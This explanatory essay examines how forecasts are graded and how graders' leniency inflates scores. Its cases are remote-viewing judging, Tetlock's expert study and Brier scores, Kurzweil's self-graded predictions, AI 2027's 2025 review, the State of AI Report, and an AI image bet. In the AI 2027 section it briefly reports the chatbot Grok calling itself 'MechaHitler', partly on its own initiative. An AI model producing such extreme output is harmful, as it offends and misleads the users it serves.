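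The effect accumulates across transcripts. Suppose a judge could rule out, for every transcript, all the places visited before it. The ninth transcript could then belong only to the ninth place, which would leave only the eighth place for the eighth transcript, and so on back to the first. Only the correct arrangement out of 362,880 would be possible, even if the subject had described nothing accurately. Real transcripts would rule out far less, but even a partial effect raises the average above the one correct pairing in nine expected by chance.

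Puthoff and colleagues replied that the pool contained several fountains, several churches and several boathouses, so a fountain one day did not let a subject rule out a fountain the next. The National Academies answer that each place still had its own combination of features. Puthoff and colleagues also overlook what the subject believed, since someone who does not expect another fountain will avoid describing one, however many remain in the pool.

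A better design gives each session its own decoys. In the National Academies' example, the experimenter draws the place for the first session from one set of four and the place for the second from another. The judge compares each description only with the four places in its own set. A judge who is guessing has a one in four chance of ranking the right place first in each session, and a one in 16 chance of doing so in both. Anything the subject learned in an earlier session can't help the judge tell the right place from the three decoys, because nobody has visited them.

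Matching descriptions against decoys can also give misleading results when subjects favour certain answers. Marks describes a 1976 experiment in which people typed descriptions of a mineral sample chosen from ten. Judges matched eight of 33 descriptions correctly, when guessing would give 3.3. But the subjects tended to describe something like opal or salt whatever the sample was, and one of those two was the target in ten sessions, when chance would give six or seven. Five of the eight hits came from those ten sessions. The other 23 sessions produced three hits, close to the 2.3 that guessing would give.

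By 1982 there were 28 published reports of formal remote-viewing experiments, and 15 of them claimed success. The National Academies accepted 13 of the 28 as properly refereed. Nine of those 13 claimed success, including seven from SRI. Eight of the nine let cues pass from one session to the next. In the ninth, Marilyn Schlitz described places in Rome from Detroit. Elmar Gruber, who had visited the places, translated her descriptions into Italian for the judges, and his choice of words could have improved a match. Schlitz and a colleague repeated the experiment without that flaw in 1984, and the result was only marginally significant.

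Decoys show how many matches to expect by chance only if nothing but a description's content can link it to its place. At SRI, a judge could also use a date, an ordered list or a remark about the previous day's visit, so one correct match in nine was too low an estimate of what a judge would achieve without any remote viewing.

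## Political experts and the excuses tested by Philip Tetlock

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the Soviet Union in the 1980s surprised both American liberals and conservatives, yet nearly all of them felt they had been right. Liberals had feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviets back towards Stalinism. Conservatives had thought the Soviet Union would never change, though the West could contain it, and afterwards they said American pressure had changed it. Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts in a form they could not reinterpret so easily, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

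### Three outcomes and a deadline

Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes questions that each offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three by likelihood, so six points meant 60%. Most questions had a deadline one, three or five years away. At the deadline, a grader only had to look up the growth figure, and the expert had no say in what the forecast had meant.

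The format also provided a simple baseline for chance, because someone who knew nothing could assign each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Tetlock called this imaginary forecaster a chimp.

Accounts of the study's size differ. The book-exchange site PaperBackSwap lists 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, while the economist John Kay gives 300 experts and 30,000 predictions. The larger prediction count probably includes each probability as a separate prediction. With three probabilities per answer, 82,361 would come from about 27,450 answers, close to Kay's rounded figure.

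The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, but they barely beat random guessing and did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, though Kay reports that they had little advantage over well-informed people from outside their field. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated these results, and that the study never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, also thinks the comparison with chance was harsh, because the questions were hard and the fixed set of answers kept random guesses from being absurd.

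Better experts differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to many subjects, and the other group foxes, because they combined many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs more often called an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes were more accurate. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, foxes would have beaten the chimp and sometimes even the trend rules, "although not by a wide margin".

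### The price of overconfidence

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was experts' overconfidence (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). When experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

The Brier score puts a price on this. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

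(p − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. An expert who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it does not. If such events happen 70% of the time, the expert's average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time also scores 0.25. The expert is right that the events are more likely than not, but loses the whole benefit of knowing this by being overconfident. Saying 70% would have lowered the average to 0.21.

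Tetlock's book mainly used two separate measures. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often events happen, and discrimination measures how well experts assign high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. The Brier score reflects both. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, describes how organisers used the score to rank teams in later forecasting tournaments.

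### What "serious possibility" meant

Calculating a Brier score requires numerical probabilities, and people can read very different numbers into the same words. In March 1951 an American intelligence report said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed on the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

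Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951. If "serious possibility" meant 20%, the report's Brier score is an excellent 0.04. Kent's own reading of 65% gives 0.42, and a reading of 80% gives 0.64. If an attack had come, the 80% reading would have scored 0.04. A friendly grader who picks the reading afterwards can therefore give the report the same excellent score whether or not an attack happens, and can cite a board member who meant it that way.

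Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave five expressions fixed ranges of probability. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision. He conceded one strong point to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen meaning. He eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A survey of analysts by his colleague David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

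The poets' complaint about numbers is weaker when forecasters can use them well. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the coarse categories of everyday expressions made them less accurate, so some of the extra precision was real information.

### Four ways to explain a miss

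Tetlock's experts had committed to numbers, outcomes and dates, so they could not easily claim to have meant something else. Many of those who had been wrong argued instead that the result should not count against them.

One topic was whether Canada would break up. An expert who had given this a 90% chance of happening by a date in the late 1990s could defend the failed forecast in four ways. The expert could say that it almost happened, since separatists lost the 1995 Quebec referendum by only about one percentage point, or that the timing was off and Quebec would still leave one day. The expert could also say that the forecast had assumed a deep recession, which never came, so its conditions were not met. Finally, the expert could call it the right mistake to make, because it is better for a government to prepare needlessly for a break-up than to be caught unprepared by one.

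Any of these excuses might be true. History depends partly on luck, and a vote that close could have gone the other way. It would be unfair to treat the Canadian expert's forecast as no better than a 90% forecast that Switzerland would break up. But a near miss can justify a probability of 45% without justifying one of 90%.

The experts' selective use of this excuse is harder to defend. Collins reports that they commonly called their own misses near misses, but almost none of them asked for the same allowance for other people whose predictions failed. If history is so unpredictable that a failed forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, the same must be true of a rival's failed forecast and of successful ones. An expert who confidently predicted that Canada would stay together was nearly wrong, and should get slightly less credit for being right.

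Hindsight bias also led many experts to remember giving what happened a higher probability than they had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Without the written record, some experts would have remembered their misses as hits and needed no excuse.

The excuses mattered because they let experts keep the beliefs behind their forecasts. Tetlock calculated how far experts should have changed their minds after a surprise, given the odds they had stated earlier. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have dropped from 80% to 50%, a typical fox's would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog's to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the theory that had just led them to a wrong forecast.

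### Giving everyone the same credit

To test the excuses, Tetlock recalculated the scores with credit for predicted events that almost happened or might still happen, and for preferring one kind of error to another. He wanted to see whether hedgehogs would then catch up with foxes.

In an invented example, three forecasters estimate how likely an event is within five years, and it does not happen in that time. To give credit for a close call, the grader treats the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0. If the event happens in the seventh year, the grader might give more credit by treating the outcome as 0.5.

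| Stated probability | Brier score, no credit | With close-call credit | With late-arrival credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Close-call credit helps the boldest forecaster most in absolute terms. When both receive it, the gap between the forecasters who said 90% and 60% shrinks from 0.45 to 0.27. If only the forecaster who said 90% asks for the credit, that forecaster's score falls to 0.36, which matches the score of the one who said 60%, so the two appear equally good. The forecaster who said 10% has no reason to ask, because the credit would make their score worse.

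Leniency therefore affects scores differently when it applies to everyone than when forecasters have to request it. A rule that treats an event as having partly happened must also partly penalise people who said it wouldn't. When forecasters apply for credit only after their own misses, scores can rise but never fall. Technology forecasters who grade themselves can easily inflate their scores this way, since they seldom regrade their rivals at the same time.

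Late-arrival credit can go further than its supporters intend. In the table, it gives the forecasters who said 90% and 10% the same score, even though the event missed the deadline. The credit makes sense if the aim is to find out who understood the general trend, but much less sense if someone had to decide whether to prepare within five years. It also needs its own final date. Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that his questions covered too short a period for long-term trends to show. Collins answers that hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about those trends.

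To allow for the "right mistake", a grader can make false alarms count for less than missed dangers. Suppose a danger strikes in one case out of five. Under the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always says 90% averages 0.65, one who always says 60% averages 0.32, and one who always says 10% averages 0.17. If false alarms count for only a quarter as much, the averages become 0.16, 0.10 and 0.16. The forecaster who says 90% now scores the same as the one who says 10%, even though 10% is much closer to the true rate.

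That may be fair to an expert who said beforehand that missing a danger would be four times as bad as a false alarm. But with these weights, a forecaster gets the best score by always saying 50% when the true rate is 20%. A cautious government would do better to ask for an honest estimate of 20% and then decide how much to spend on preparing for the danger.

Collins writes in his review that none of Tetlock's adjustments to the scores in the hedgehogs' favour closed the gap, but he does not say how much of it remained. The result still weakens the excuses as an explanation of the hedgehogs' poor record, because Tetlock had tried scoring rules that gave weight to their arguments.

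Tetlock and colleagues later tried a similar check on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had broken out before then.

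Even with equal treatment, a grader still has to decide which events nearly happened, and one who knows everyone's forecasts could choose the near misses that suit a favoured forecaster. The study was also small, and the researchers list a flawed probability scale and rushed forecasters among its faults. It is better evidence of how much the grader's choice can matter than of how good specialists are.

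The researchers also made "controversy adjustments" for questions they had worded unclearly. A good question should pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Their nuclear question asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. A country like Israel, which most experts believe has the bomb but which has never declared it, would not count. An expert who objects to that has found a real gap between the wording and what most people want to know. The objection is to the question, so any correction should apply to everyone who answered it.

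### Cochrane's case for the hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane argued that Tetlock had tested the wrong kind of forecast. In Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguished unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter, from conditional ones, such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to the economy if the government passed it. He agreed that economists are poor at unconditional forecasts, because too many unpredictable shocks affect the outcome. But he said they know the general effects of taxes, tariffs and minimum wages, even if they struggle to put numbers on them.

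Cochrane thought that being a hedgehog helps with conditional forecasts, because a few simple principles of supply and demand keep an economist from getting lost in detail. His main example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would lead to stagflation, in which prices and unemployment are both high, rather than bring unemployment down. Friedman ignored the large computer models of the day and was right.

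Friedman's forecast was the risky kind that Popper wanted. But Cochrane picked it knowing that it had come true, and he does not count the hedgehogs whose simple logic misled them. His other example is Ronald Reagan, whose core principles he says "proved to be right", but he doesn't say what would have proved them wrong.

Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that Cochrane's idea was worth testing but that this would be very hard to do. A government rarely enacts a policy exactly as the forecaster imagined it. If it passes something similar and the predicted result does not follow, the forecaster can say the conditions were never met, as experts in Tetlock's study had done.

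They also gave two empirical reasons for doubt, which are weaker. First, they had no evidence that experts predict changes of policy any better or worse than they predict events. But Cochrane claimed that economists can say what follows from a policy, which does not require predicting whether a government will adopt it. Second, they said that people become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. When Tetlock split the question about Canada into detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, instead of 1. But the foxes did worst, with a total of 2.09, so this is poor evidence that hedgehogs in particular would fail at conditional forecasts.

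Gardner and Tetlock thought boldness was a better defence. When something surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. The Long Now Foundation (2007) also credits hedgehogs with occasionally getting the most distant predictions right. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether their hits justify these depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed event. People who consult many hedgehogs can avoid much of the harm from false alarms by averaging the forecasts. In Tetlock's data, the hedgehogs' average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average, because many of the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

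## Technology forecasters who grade themselves

Tetlock wrote the questions for his experts and scored their answers, but technology forecasters usually write their own predictions, and some also grade them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many forecasts for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and in January 2010 he counted 102 of 108 as correct. According to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil called 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years.

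By October the total had grown to 147 predictions. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and put his accuracy at 127 out of 147. Both totals came from the same book, so he must have divided its predictions differently. The longer list counts a forecast that most people would have servers at home or at work twice, once for storing documents and films and once for storing virtual reality environments, and he marked both correct.

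### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first checked a small sample himself. He drew ten at random from the 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009. In *Kurzweil's predictions* he judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who graded the same ten put the success rate at only 10–20%. The reader wanted every part of a paragraph to be basically right, whereas Armstrong would give a "weakly true" if most of it was. The reader added that Kurzweil would do better if each sentence counted separately.

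For a larger assessment, Armstrong split the forecasts into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so nobody could pick the ones they most wanted to praise or attack. The possible marks were true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. One person marked all 172 statements and another only ten, and the nine gave 531 verdicts in total.

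Armstrong told the volunteers to read words such as "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. But he also gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions.

Another group of about five people used Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points. They chose which statements to grade, covered all but one, and gave second opinions on 33. The table compares Kurzweil's own verdicts with those of both groups, which come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013).

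| Grader | Number of predictions | Correct or nearly correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Kurzweil's categories don't exactly match the volunteers'. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that were late, while the volunteers could use "weakly true" for any that were only roughly right. But this difference can't explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points. The volunteers marked only 27% of the statements plainly true.

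Armstrong published the volunteers' verdicts but no measure of their agreement. One reader of the data had the impression that the Youtopia volunteers agreed fairly well when two of them marked the same statement, and that the other nine disagreed more. The person who marked all 172 statements did not distort the result, because giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight changed the figures by only about one point.

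The 12-point gap between the two groups is a better guide to how much the result depends on who assesses the predictions. The Youtopia group assessed nearly all of them, so it can't have got its lower figure by picking the worst ones. But its instructions were slightly different. Armstrong told the nine volunteers to judge each statement separately from its neighbours but didn't tell the Youtopia group to do this, so its assessors may have marked down a true sentence because of a false one beside it.

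### The same predictions, read twice

Kurzweil predicted that cables "are disappearing" and that printers, displays, microphones and pointing devices would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct, pointing out that the prediction "does not say that they have already fully disappeared". Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, marked it weakly true. A reader of Armstrong's post judged each device separately and thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the rest.

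Another forecast was that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Kurzweil marked it "partially correct" because a dictation app had become one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009, though he admitted that most text was not dictated. Armstrong marked it false because keyboards were still everywhere and a US government assessment had found the software much less accurate than human transcribers, when Kurzweil had predicted it would be far more accurate. Kurzweil gave himself some credit because the technology existed, but the forecast was about how many people would use it. This did not inflate his total of 127, which excluded partially correct predictions.

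Armstrong, the outside grader, judged Kurzweil's forecast about talking assistants more generously than Kurzweil did. Kurzweil had said that spoken-language interfaces would be "ubiquitous" and would often have an animated face. He conceded that they were not yet ubiquitous and marked the forecast partially correct. Armstrong said that, apart from the face, it was a near-perfect description of Siri, the assistant Apple built into the iPhone in 2011. He took "ubiquitous" to mean that people could find such assistants everywhere, even if most did not own one, and marked the forecast weakly true.

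Kurzweil gained more from grading his forecasts about wearable computers leniently. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their shirt pockets. His illustration was a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. He also marked as essentially correct a forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a desk, and he expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

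Some of Kurzweil's readings of his own forecasts are reasonable. He argued that "personal computer" should not mean only what shops now sell under that name, and a smartphone is clearly a computer. But the same broad reading can make a forecast too easy to meet. Rennie cites a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of their tasks, the forecast can't show foresight, because it was already true when he made it. BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

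### Late, or wrong?

Kurzweil's main defence was that his forecasts had looked unlikely when he made them. He wrote that his critics had said he was out by decades or centuries, or that what he predicted would never happen, not that he was a few years out. His example was his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in conversation. If a computer first passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thought his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

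Kurzweil has a point, and Tetlock gave similar credit for predictions that came true late when he rescored his experts. But Kurzweil's 86% combines the late predictions with the correct ones. Without the late ones, his own figure is 78%.

Lateness matters more in technology than Kurzweil allows. He says he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and Rennie notes that a company relying on his dates for speech translation could have been in trouble. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and defended the prediction by saying that IBM would have one running in 2012. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed. When a quantity grows exponentially, graders can describe the same miss as a few years' delay or an eightfold error, depending on whether they are friendly or hostile.

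A reader of Armstrong's first post raised the same objection to his two-year grace period, complaining that for a ten-year forecast of something nearly everyone expects, "good timing is the only impressive part". Most technologies also stay in use once they arrive, so extra time tends to help anyone who predicts new technology, with or without insight.

Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019 had twice as long to come true, but they still did poorly. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and in 2020 he collected 3,078 verdicts from 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked every statement. The volunteers judged 24% true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false, including 50% plainly false.

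This time he measured agreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each statement, with true scored as 1 and false as 5. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if the verdicts are spread evenly across all five answers, and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, so the volunteers agreed only moderately. All 34 agreed on just five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and marked all five false. They disagreed most (1.7) about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

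Armstrong had asked the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A grader who allowed one more year would have counted both as hits, although the pandemic had little to do with Kurzweil's theory of technological progress.

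### Counting trivial predictions

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 included two adjoining statements about roads. One of the volunteers marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as true, but noted that the second seemed only trivially true. Scoring the two statements separately gives Kurzweil 50% for the passage, although the interesting part of the forecast failed.

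Trivial predictions are hard to remove fairly after the fact. The volunteer worried that the statement might look trivial only in hindsight, and other readers argued at length over whether anyone could have been sure in 1999 that China's economy would keep growing. In the 2019 assessment, the best-scoring statement was that the human underclass "continues as an issue". Armstrong defended even this one, because some people in 1999 had expected technology to bring something close to utopia.

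Graders can avoid arguing about what was obvious if they know how other forecasters would have done. Armstrong wrote that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how he calculated the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression. Several readers suggested ways to measure that rate. One proposed comparing Kurzweil's forecasts with those in a 1998 book by the remote viewer Joseph McMoneagle, who had predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory.

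A more useful suggestion was to reverse some of the predictions so they would act as decoys. One group of assessors would see "technology X will be ubiquitous" and another would see "technology X will not be ubiquitous", and neither would know which was Kurzweil's. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second accepted their version, the total would be 115%. Since both statements can't be true, the extra 15 points would come from lenient matching.

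Without such a check, a forecaster's score depends heavily on which predictions are listed and who grades them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. The programmer Dan Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared and got 7%. The two figures are not directly comparable because Kurzweil had graded a different list, but a reader who followed the article's link would not have found support for the 86%.

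### Turning AI 2027 into a rate of progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might advance, with systems going from automating all coding to far surpassing humans in general during 2027. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

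The group calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months after the scenario came out. Based on those dates alone, the pace was about a third.

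A pace is more informative than a hit or a miss because it shows how late something was. Unlike Kurzweil's "essentially correct", it also treats early and late arrivals alike, since anything that happens faster than predicted gets a pace above 1. OpenAI's annualised revenue, for example, reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. The method works less well if events diverge from the scenario, because there may then be no sensible way to measure progress along it.

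Seven of the 15 numerical predictions the group combined were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Averaging all 15 gave a pace of 75%, and the median was 84%. The group preferred to combine the results within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians.

An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose that seven predictions about computing power are on pace, and that four other categories contain two predictions each, all at half pace. The average over the 15 predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or about 73%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. The first average is higher because it gives computing power nearly half the weight instead of a fifth.

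The group used categories because it was less unsure about computing power than about what AI systems would be able to do with it. That is sensible, though it would have been more convincing if the group had published the weights with the scenario. The group at least chose the method that made its scenario look less accurate. The choice affects the forecast dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff. By the same arithmetic, a pace of 84% would put them between about May 2027 and June 2028.

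Two of the measurements were also open to dispute. One, tracked by the research organisation METR, was the length of coding task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the forecasters' April 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had shown readers, which contained an error. A lenient grader could say that the forecasters had really meant the model. The forecasters reported both figures, but readers in 2025 could see only the curve, so a strict rule would count 0.66.

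The other prediction was about how much AI tools speed up the software side of AI research. The AI Futures Project had set its starting estimate for early 2025 before METR published a trial in which developers took longer with AI tools than without them, and it later decided that this estimate was too high. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the beginning of the year, so it graded the prediction well behind pace. In replies to readers, the group said that progress over the year had been significant and that the grade was arguably too harsh, but it kept the original prediction as the standard.

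The group could also compare its errors with those of other forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that collected predictions about that year in advance. Respondents expected the best system to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. The scenario was also too optimistic, predicting 85% by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5%. The respondents did worse on revenue, underestimating the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

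### What others could check

The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and how the group resolved each one, so anyone who prefers a different weighting can calculate a new average. The group also quoted the scenario's descriptive passages in full, commented on them, and concluded that most were on pace. The wording of these passages gave the group much more freedom in grading them than it had with the numerical predictions.

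The scenario had said, for instance, that coding systems would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The group did not find especially heavy use of either but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct. The scenario had also said that AI systems would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not encouraged. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users prompted it and partly on its own. Even with the footnote, the group could not decide how far this incident counted against the prediction.

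Readers challenged other verdicts. One asked what the scenario meant by saying developers would update models "frequently", and would have given that prediction a B or B minus. Another asked how passages about the fictional system Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no real system yet matched its ability to carry out long tasks. The group acknowledged that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario appeared, which made it an easy point.

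Other people have graded the scenario too. Someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors runs *AI 2027 Tracker*, using AI agents to gather evidence each week and approving every change of verdict by hand. The site shows counterevidence and the history of each verdict, so readers can see when and why it changed. Its creator is not neutral, however, having praised the scenario for doing a "great job" of outlining the forces behind AI progress.

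An outside grader can be lenient as well. *Checking in on AI-2027* graded a prediction for August 2025 about OSWorld, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. The post used a revised test, OSWorld-Verified, which had since replaced the original, reasoning that skilled people score around 70% on both and that neither seems much harder than the other. The substitution may be fair, but the grader made it after seeing the scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on the new test in late September, a month late and three percentage points short of the prediction, and the post called this "remarkably accurate". A strict grader would have marked the prediction as a miss, or as impossible to resolve because the original test had been replaced.

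### Half credit at the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the next year. The following edition marks each as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a reason. According to State of AI Report (2026), its editors never change the wording after publication. Of the 69 predictions marked so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

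A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example by naming the wrong company or a threshold that nobody quite reached. This category can matter a lot, since five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partials and only two were hits.

| Predictions made in | Number | Hits only | Half credit for partials | Full credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
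| 2018–2024 | 59 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

2025 looks slightly better than the earlier years combined if partials get full credit, but it is by far the worst year on record if only hits count. Ten predictions are too few to show that the forecasters got worse or the graders more generous, but anyone who saw only the half-credit figure would miss how unusual the year was. The report's yearly table labels the half-credit figure "accuracy". It also lists the hits, partials and misses, and the editors advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" because the editors grade the predictions themselves.

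They are stricter than Kurzweil about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 they marked this as a miss. Chips were central to American export controls by 2022, and Kurzweil would probably have called the prediction essentially correct, but they left it as a miss.

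The editors also argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for their record, since most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. If so, even a 48% success rate could be impressive. But like Kurzweil's assessors, they have no measure of how often such predictions would match events by chance.

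## Two disputed predictions about AI: the image bet and "90% of code"

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a skeptic that AI image generators would soon follow complicated instructions, and the two agreed on written terms. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would soon write 90% of code, giving a deadline but not defining what he meant. Both men later announced too early that they had been right. Alexander had to retract his announcement, but people could still argue about what Amodei had predicted.

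### Five prompts, ten pictures each

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which drew attractive pictures but mixed up instructions with several parts. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, DALL-E 2 sometimes put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly "compositionality". Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

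Alexander gives the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. On 1 June 2025 he would choose the best image model available and give it five prompts:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven carrying a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory who looks at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
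- 3D render: an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer who stands inside a cathedral and holds a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

These terms fixed the date, the number of attempts and the pass mark. They did not specify whether the man or the cat should be wearing the top hat, or how red the basketball had to be, so people could still disagree about whether an image passed.

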